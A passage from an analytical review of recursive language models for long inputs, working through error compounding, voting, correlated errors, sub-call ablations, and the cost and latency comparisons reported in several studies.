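|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 8 | 47.5% | 93.2% | 44.3% |
| K/2 | 16 | 67.2% | 86.0% | 57.8% |
| K/4 | 32 | 79.9% | 73.2% | 58.5% |
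| K/8 | 64 | 87.1% | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| K/16 | 128 | 91.0% | 27.9% | 25.4% |

Shorter leaves probably produce fewer false alarms each, in which case the best length would be shorter than in this table. A merge step that checks reported matches also helps. If it rejected nine out of ten false alarms and no real matches, accuracy with 32 leaves would be 77%.

### Counts

In a count, errors add up instead of multiplying, and those in opposite directions cancel. Suppose each of 32 leaves contains 100 complaints about late delivery, and the model's count for each leaf is typically off by three in either direction. The total of 3,200 is typically off by 3 · √32, or about 17, which is half a percent. But if the model misses three complaints in every leaf, perhaps because it doesn't recognize a common phrase, the errors don't cancel and the total is off by 96.

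How much an error of 17 matters depends on the question. In the developers' OOLONG trace, the totals were 200 description questions and 240 numeric ones, so each total could have been off by 17 without changing which was larger. But when the answer to an OOLONG question is the number itself, an answer that is off by 17 earns less than 1% of the credit.

Errors can also cancel when a direct call labels the whole list, so cancellation isn't an advantage of splitting. Splitting can still help by lowering the error rate per message and letting code do the addition. It may also prevent some answers from being lost. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that outputs a program couldn't parse became much more common when a call contained more than 200 items, and reached nearly 30% at 2,000 items. With smaller batches, a malformed output affects only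 one batch, which the program can run again.

### Repeating calls and voting

The probabilities also multiply only if nothing corrects a wrong leaf. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, corrected such errors by voting. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used a separate call for each move, and each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.

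MAKER repeated the call for each move until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, v. If the correct answer has probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the correct one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v).

At 99% accuracy per call, a model without voting would almost never complete a million moves without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance of a flawless run to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The probabilities for each move still multiply, but with a lead of four each is so close to 1 that the product stays high. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and a lead of three, and it solved the puzzle without an error.

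In the example with 32 leaves, if all of them have to be right and each call is 80% accurate, voting until one answer leads by three votes would raise the accuracy of the whole system from 0.076% to about 60%. A lead of five would raise it to 97%, with an average of about eight calls per leaf. Because the 32 leaves together contain the input once, this amounts to reading the input about eight times.

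This is a better argument for splitting than Corollary 5. Voting works only if the correct answer is more common than any wrong one, which is likely when calls are 80% accurate and much less likely when they are 0.37% accurate. Splitting can therefore make voting work by dividing a task that is too hard for it into many smaller ones.

Voting can also reduce false alarms. If one leaf matters and the program accepts a match only when at least two of three calls report it, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.03%, and overall accuracy rises from 58.5% to about 89%.

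However, voting works only if the program can tell when two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches, and they show that the expected computation then grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call. If a call returns 100 labels, each 99% likely to be right, only 37% of the lists are entirely correct, and voting takes 2.7 times as much computation as it would with one label per call. With 1,000 labels, it takes about 23,000 times as much. Voting on each label separately avoids this. Summaries are harder to vote on because two good summaries of the same text almost never match word for word.

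The puzzle also suits splitting unusually well because the next call needs to know only the position of the disks, so a handoff loses nothing. Anchan and Sen calculate that over a million steps, the error rate of handoffs has to be about one in a million or less, however good the voting is. A summary of a contract is unlikely to be that reliable.

### Errors that occur together

These calculations assume that errors are independent, both between repeated calls on the same piece and between different pieces. If they aren't, voting works less well, but the chance that all the pieces are right may be higher.

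On the Towers of Hanoi, errors in repeated calls were close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted removed some of these shared errors.

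Errors are much more strongly correlated in other tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, gives the effective number of votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where N is the number of attempts and r is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent ones. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy didn't solve the problem.

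Using different models may not solve it either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

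Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy, however many votes are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives such a limit for committees of models. In a simple version that Anchan and Sen use, all the calls repeat a single result with probability r and are otherwise independent. The error rate of the vote then can't fall below r times the error rate of one call. If r is 0.1 and a single call is right on 80% of the leaves, 2% of the leaves stay wrong however often the program repeats the calls. If all 32 leaves have to be right, overall accuracy can't exceed 52%.

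Correlation between errors in different pieces can help. Suppose a model understands the category "description" in 80% of documents and labels every leaf correctly there, but misunderstands it in the rest and gets every leaf wrong. Each leaf is still 80% accurate on average, but all 32 are right 80% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if the errors were independent.

Accuracy can also be lower than independence predicts. If the model misreads exactly one passage in every document, 31 of 32 leaves are right, and independence would predict a correct answer 36% of the time, but the actual figure is zero. Theorem 3's bound is therefore a guaranteed minimum only if the errors are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work out sales taxes. Their accuracy can exceed the product of the step accuracies if errors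 cluster on the same hard cases, and fall below it if errors are spread out or come from handoffs.

In one large test, multiplying the success rates for single subtasks greatly underestimated how often a model completed the whole task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents complete chains of requests to online services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so it would pass about 35% of 20-step chains if failures were independent. It passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading doesn't recheck every intermediate result in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones too. The test used dependent steps rather than pieces of a document, so the effect may not be the same size when a document is split.

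Variation between documents can produce a real power law. Suppose the leaf accuracy q varies between documents with probability density 4q³ between 0 and 1. The average leaf accuracy is then 80%, and the average chance that all L leaves are right is 4/(4 + L). That is 11% for 32 leaves and 1.2% for 320, so each doubling of a long input roughly halves the accuracy. But direct inference would show a similar curve if ρ varied between documents, so a power law in a splitting system's average scores would not confirm Corollary 5.

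### Merges and the number of pieces per cut

Theorem 3, the developers' accuracy theorem, also counts merge errors once per level. A program that splits its input in two for five rounds performs 31 merges, one wherever two branches of the tree meet. The developers' cost theorem includes all 31, but Theorem 3 includes only five. This makes no difference when code does the merging, but if a model does it and gets each merge right 98% of the time, all five merges succeed 90% of the time and all 31 succeed 53% of the time.

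If a question depends on a single leaf, five is the right number of merges to count, because the answer passes through only five on its way to the top. In the example, accuracy would be 80% times 90%, or 72%, and it would fall as a power law as the input grew. So the corollary's power law does hold in a narrower case, where only one leaf matters, merging is imperfect and the other leaves produce no false alarms.

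Cutting the input into 32 pieces at once would require only one merge, but the model would have to combine 32 partial results. Theorem 4 gives cutting in two every time as the lowest-cost choice, but that choice minimizes only an upper bound on cost. The bound allows for up to nk/τ leaves, where k is the number of pieces per cut, so it rises with k even when the real number of leaves doesn't. If the pieces divide evenly, there are n/τ leaves for any k, and the total cost of merging falls as k increases. Under the developers' assumption that merging k results costs k units, combining 16 leaves costs 30 units with k = 2, 20 with k = 4 and 16 with k = 16.

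The planner doesn't follow Theorem 4 anyway. It starts from

k = √(n · c_in / c⊕),

rounded up, where c_in is the price of an input token and c⊕ is the cost of merging per piece, and then raises k if its accuracy test fails. This k grows with the length of the input. The formula also has no value when merging is free, as it is for the four task types in which code does the merging, so the developers must use some positive cost there.

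Theorem 4 is about cost, but they say that their experiment with random numbers of pieces validates it because accuracy fell. Their explanation of the drop even gives k = 2 as an example of a bad choice, with "too few chunks, large context rot".

### Inputs longer than the window

Beyond K, where the formula for direct inference describes no real call, one of the developers' two baselines keeps the first K tokens. If the answer depends on one fact that is equally likely to be anywhere in the input, that fact survives with probability K/n, and accuracy is

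A(K) · K/n.

Accuracy under truncation also follows a power law. At eight windows, with the same ρ and A₀ as before, truncation gives 5.9%, 16 times the formula's 0.37%. At 64 windows it gives 0.7%, while the formula gives practically zero. So on a needle test, the accuracy of the developers' baseline can't decay exponentially past the window, even if context rot is exponential inside it.

With eight windows, splitting is still far more accurate than truncation on such a question, at 80% without false alarms and 58.5% with them. But with a 1% false alarm rate, its accuracy falls exponentially as the number of windows grows. Truncation would overtake it at about 135 windows, where both methods would be right only about 0.35% of the time.

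Truncation does worse on questions that need more of the text. If the answer requires two facts in unrelated places, truncation keeps both with probability (K/n)². An exact count over the whole input can be right only by luck, although the first K tokens may be enough to show which of two categories is larger. The developers' other baseline counts every overlong input as wrong, so its accuracy is zero on inputs longer than K.

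Neither baseline can therefore test the exponential law on inputs longer than the window.

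## Whether recursion does the work, and what it costs

An RLM differs from direct inference in two ways. It keeps the input outside the context window, where code can search it, and it recursively calls models on pieces of the input. If most of the gain comes from the first, an ordinary agent with a search command should do nearly as well.

### Removing the sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues ran their RLM without sub-calls (a recursion depth of zero) and with up to one, two or three levels of them. They also ran two coding agents, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, once with the whole input in the prompt and once with the input in a file. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1. The other systems ran on GPT-5, with smaller GPT-5 models for the RLM's sub-calls and for the summaries in compaction. The scores are percentages.

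| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18 | 0 | 32 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in prompt | 12 | 0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, input in file | 62 | 84 | 48 | 6.5 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
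| RLM, one level | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| RLM, two levels | 66 | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Offloading is enough for search. On BrowseComp-Plus, sub-calls added at most four points to the RLM's 88%, and OpenCode beat every version of the RLM. On CodeQA, the four RLM scores differed by at most about four questions out of 50. Belcak and colleagues' models searched files without making leaf calls, and their results fit this pattern.

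Sub-calls matter more on OOLONG, where the model has to label nearly every line. Without them, the RLM scored below direct inference, because it had to sort the questions with keyword rules. For example, a rule that "who" signals a person misses a listed question beginning "What king is satirized".

The OOLONG-Pairs results are harder to interpret. Each level of sub-calls raised the score, but most of the gain over direct inference came without sub-calls, which took the score from 0.1% to 43.9%. The RLM can return a stored list of thousands of pairs, whereas a coding agent normally writes out its final answer itself, which probably explains much of OpenCode's low score of 4.8%. The scoring also magnifies differences in labeling, because a system has to identify both users correctly to get a pair. A system that correctly identifies 66% of the qualifying users gets about 44% of the pairs, and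 one that identifies 87% gets about 76%.

The two versions of the RLM also had different instructions. The version without sub-calls was given sample programs that search for keywords, while the version with sub-calls was given programs that split a text and query a model about each piece. Sample programs strongly affect GPT-5's OOLONG score, so this difference may account for part of the 20-point gap.

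### A second test of the sub-calls

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated the comparison in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. The table shows how many points the RLM gained or lost when it could make one level of sub-calls.

| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
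| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On the two search tasks, every effect changed direction, so those differences are probably mostly due to chance. On OOLONG, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons, but GPT-5's gain shrank from 20 points to 2.5. The Apple researchers had GPT-5-mini judge the answers, which may explain some of the change because it may have accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

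Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion "is not the primary driver" of an RLM's performance. They have good evidence for this on search tasks, but they didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest benefit from deeper recursion.

They also tested OOLONG at lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 50 questions at each length, and about 500 questions from LongBench-v2. In these tests, the RLM often did worse than direct inference on inputs under 131,000 tokens. Recursion was more useful for code and structured data than for ordinary documents and dialogue histories. The researchers suggest that a program can easily navigate a well-organized codebase, while the other tasks require understanding evidence spread throughout the text.

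### Choosing among eight programs

Alizadeh and colleagues propose running several programs and choosing one by how certain the model seems. Their method, SRLM, works with or without sub-calls:

1. The model makes eight independent attempts at the question, each with its own program.
2. The scaffold keeps the attempts that reached the most common answer.
3. During each attempt, the model states its confidence at every step, as a number up to 100. The scaffold divides each number by 100, takes the logarithm and adds up the results.
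4. The scaffold multiplies this sum by the number of tokens the model wrote, and selects the attempt whose score is closest to zero.

If νₜ is the confidence at step t and Len(p) is the number of tokens in attempt p, the score is

s(p) = Len(p) · Σ ln(νₜ/100).

A 2,000-token attempt with three steps at 90% confidence each scores about −632. A 4,000-token attempt with three steps at 70% each scores about −4,280, so the scaffold selects the shorter, more confident attempt.

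| Model | Attempts | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with sub-calls | 1 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5, with sub-calls | 8 | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, no sub-calls | 1 | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5, no sub-calls | 8 | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, with sub-calls | 1 | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, with sub-calls | 8 | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, no sub-calls | 1 | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
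| Qwen3-Coder, no sub-calls | 8 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 |

Eight attempts scored between 4.9 and 22.6 points higher than one in all 12 comparisons. Simple voting may explain much of this gain. Under the published formulas, all the attempts left after the second step have the same answer unless several answers tie for most common, so confidence and length can change the answer only when there is a tie. Ties may be common, because eight programs can produce eight different counts, and this could be why the full method did better than voting alone in the researchers' tests.

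The paper describes the gains as coming "under the same wall-clock time budget". The eight attempts run in parallel, so they take about as long as one, but they use roughly eight times as many tokens. Direct inference had only one attempt. The results support making several attempts, but they don't show that eight programs are a better use of money than repeated direct calls.

### More levels of recursion

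The recursion depth in these experiments is a limit, so a run that may use three levels might use only one. For GPT-5, raising the limit from one to three helped on OOLONG-Pairs and made little difference elsewhere. Qwen3-Coder had less consistent results:

| Levels of sub-calls | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 46 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56 | 44.7 | 48 | 23.1 |
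| 2 | 54 | 68 | 26 | 19 |
| 3 | 44 | 68.7 | 32 | 21.1 |

Zhang and colleagues blame faulty code for the losses. With one level of recursion, a sub-call only has to answer a question about a text, but with two, it can start another RLM, which has to write its own working program. Qwen3-Coder's runs contained syntax errors (code that Python can't run) much more often than GPT-5's, even when the final answer was right. Each extra program raises the risk of failure. If 20 sub-programs each have an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

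The syntax error counts come from runs with one level, so they are indirect evidence about deeper runs. Syntax errors also don't explain why adding a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 23 points, or about 35 of the 150 questions. One possible reason is that a failed sub-call does little harm in a search if the documents it was reading were irrelevant, whereas on OOLONG it leaves part of the list uncounted.

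A second level of recursion didn't help in Wang's replication either. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1% to 33.7% and Kimi K2 from 60% to 55%. On the needle test, DeepSeek fell from 85% to 70%, and Kimi stayed at 90%. Each test had only 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop on the needle test amounts to three questions.

In one of those failures, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics: 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Wang sees this as a sign that deep recursion makes a model lose track of its input. The question also asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently because the item's name was missing. But the plain model answered all 20 questions correctly, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

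Yang and colleagues proved that a fixed number of recursion levels can't solve more problems than good compaction, but their proof is a poor guide to scores in practice. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scored 76% with three levels of recursion and 0.1% with compaction.

### Coding agents as readers

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, tested whether a standard coding agent could replace a specialized scaffold. They put each text in files and gave OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5, the question and the location of the files. Codex could freely search and read the files and write scripts. They randomly sampled 200 questions from each benchmark. The table shows scores in percent and the average cost per question.

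| System | OOLONG lists | OOLONG game transcripts | LongBench-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, "full context" | 59.2 ($1.42) | 22.5 ($0.77) | 61.0 ($0.43) |
| RLM | 64.4 ($0.92) | 23.1 ($0.09) | 54.0 ($0.36) |
| Codex | 71.8 ($0.19) | 33.7 ($0.42) | 61.5 ($0.13) |

The "full context" row includes some inputs that were split. When an input exceeded 200,000 tokens, the researchers cut it into overlapping windows of that size and had GPT-5 read each one, then merge the answers. The lists averaged 536,000 tokens, so the RLM's five-point lead on them is partly a lead over a simpler form of decomposition. On LongBench-v2, where inputs averaged 188,000 tokens, the RLM scored seven points below full context.

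Codex's result on the lists suggests that sub-calls aren't always essential when every line matters. One question asked which user had the most contradictory pairs of sentences, out of 1,772 pairs. Codex wrote a script to label the pairs, without a model reading each one. The script looked for words such as "no" and "never", and after examining the output, Codex added rules for mismatched quantities, such as "only one" against "a series". Zhang and colleagues used only one of OOLONG's sets of lists, and keyword rules may work better on some of the others.

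On the full BrowseComp-Plus collection of 100,000 documents, about 750 million tokens, Codex scored 88.5%. Cao and colleagues left out the RLM because running it on the whole collection would have taken too long. Giving Codex a BM25 search tool lowered its score to 78.5%. With the tool, Codex ran fewer searches of its own, and the researchers suspect it relied too much on the tool's imperfect rankings.

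### Average prices and expensive runs

Zhang and colleagues report these average costs per question with GPT-5:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inference | $0.13 | – | $0.14 | $0.16 |
| Compaction | $1.31 | $0.57 | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | $0.18 | $0.44 | $0.37 | $0.69 |
| RLM, one level | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |
| RLM, two levels | $0.15 | $0.55 | $1.10 | $0.33 |
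| RLM, three levels | $0.15 | $0.51 | $0.51 | $0.39 |

With one level of sub-calls, the RLM cost about three times as much as direct inference on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. Sub-calls can lower the RLM's cost, and on OOLONG-Pairs they halved it, probably because the cheaper GPT-5-mini did work that GPT-5 would otherwise have done.

An RLM can also cost less than reading the whole input once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read the 6 to 11 million tokens of a BrowseComp-Plus question would cost $1.50 to $2.75, compared with $0.99 for the RLM. The RLM saves money by leaving most of the documents unread, whereas compaction can't skip them. With Qwen3-Coder, compaction averaged $8.98 per question and got 38% right, while the RLM averaged $0.84 and got 44.7% right.

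The median RLM run cost less than the median direct call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer were very expensive and raised the averages. On OOLONG with two levels, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Those figures would result if, for example, one run in 50 cost $24 and the others cost about $0.64 each. The average is enough to budget for thousands of questions, but someone asking a single question might want a spending limit.

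Coding agents can be expensive too. Claude Code averaged $0.98 on OOLONG with the input in a file, more than twice the RLM's $0.43, though part of the difference comes from the price of Claude Opus 4.1. With the input in the prompt instead, Claude Code averaged $3.43 and scored eight points lower.

### Waiting for the answer

Zhang and colleagues' RLM makes its sub-calls one at a time. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder labeled the list in eight batches, which took 77 seconds. The batches didn't depend on each other, so running them in parallel might have taken about ten seconds. Parallel calls could save much more time on OOLONG, where Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls in its correct runs. At three seconds each, 500 calls in a row would take 25 minutes.

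Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price, and it doesn't help when one call needs the result of another. Zhang and colleagues say that sequential sub-calls cause most of the delay in the slowest runs, and suggest stopping such runs after a time limit.

The delay is hardest to justify when direct reading already works. On the needle test, Wang found that DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds reading directly, 89.3 seconds with one level of sub-calls and 344.5 seconds with two, while accuracy fell with each level. Kimi with two levels took up to 545.5 seconds per question.

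### What a comparison at equal cost requires

A fair comparison would let direct inference spend as much as the RLM does, using the extra money for repeated tries. On OOLONG, one RLM run costs about as much as three direct calls to GPT-5. Suppose each call has a 44% chance of being right, the calls fail independently, and wrong answers never match. Taking the most common of three answers, and picking at random when all three differ, gives

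0.44³ + 3 · 0.44² · 0.56 + 0.44 · 0.56² ≈ 55%.

That is almost the same as the RLM's 56%. These assumptions favor direct inference, since a model often repeats its mistakes, and two wrong answers to a "more common or less common" question can easily match. Still, the calculation shows why a 12-point gain at three times the price doesn't establish that splitting is better. But on OOLONG-Pairs, direct inference scores 0.1%, so a second try would hardly help.

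The test should allow voting across repeated RLM runs as well as repeated direct calls, so it should cover several budgets. It should use inputs that fit in the window, use the same models for both methods, and choose among answers without using the answer key. The cost has to include failed runs and account for caching, because repeated direct calls can reuse the cached input.

Token counts can overstate how much money recursion saves, because cached input is cheaper than new input. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a single agent used about 1,029,000 tokens per task on the TextCraft-Synth benchmark, and a recursive agent used 196,000 on the same tasks. But nearly all of the single agent's tokens were cached input. If cached input costs a tenth as much as new input, and output costs five times as much as new input, the recursive agent is only about 20% cheaper. On easy tasks, it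 used more tokens than the single agent.

An apparent advantage can also disappear when the budgets are matched. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) studies how coding agents should choose which files to read. Selecting only the files that two attempts agreed on was far more accurate than using the selection from a single attempt. But the agent fixed about as many software problems with either selection when the single attempt was limited to the same number of files.

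None of the RLM trials by Zhang, Alizadeh, Wang or Cao and their colleagues gave direct inference the same amount of money for repeated attempts. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, came closer by limiting an RLM and other scaffolds to the same number of model calls (100 on most benchmarks). Their tasks tested reasoning and programming rather than long inputs, and they note that the same number of calls can differ in cost and time. They also found that their own scaffold, which uses some of its calls to decide what to do next, kept improving as the call limit rose but could do worse than a simpler one when the limit was low.
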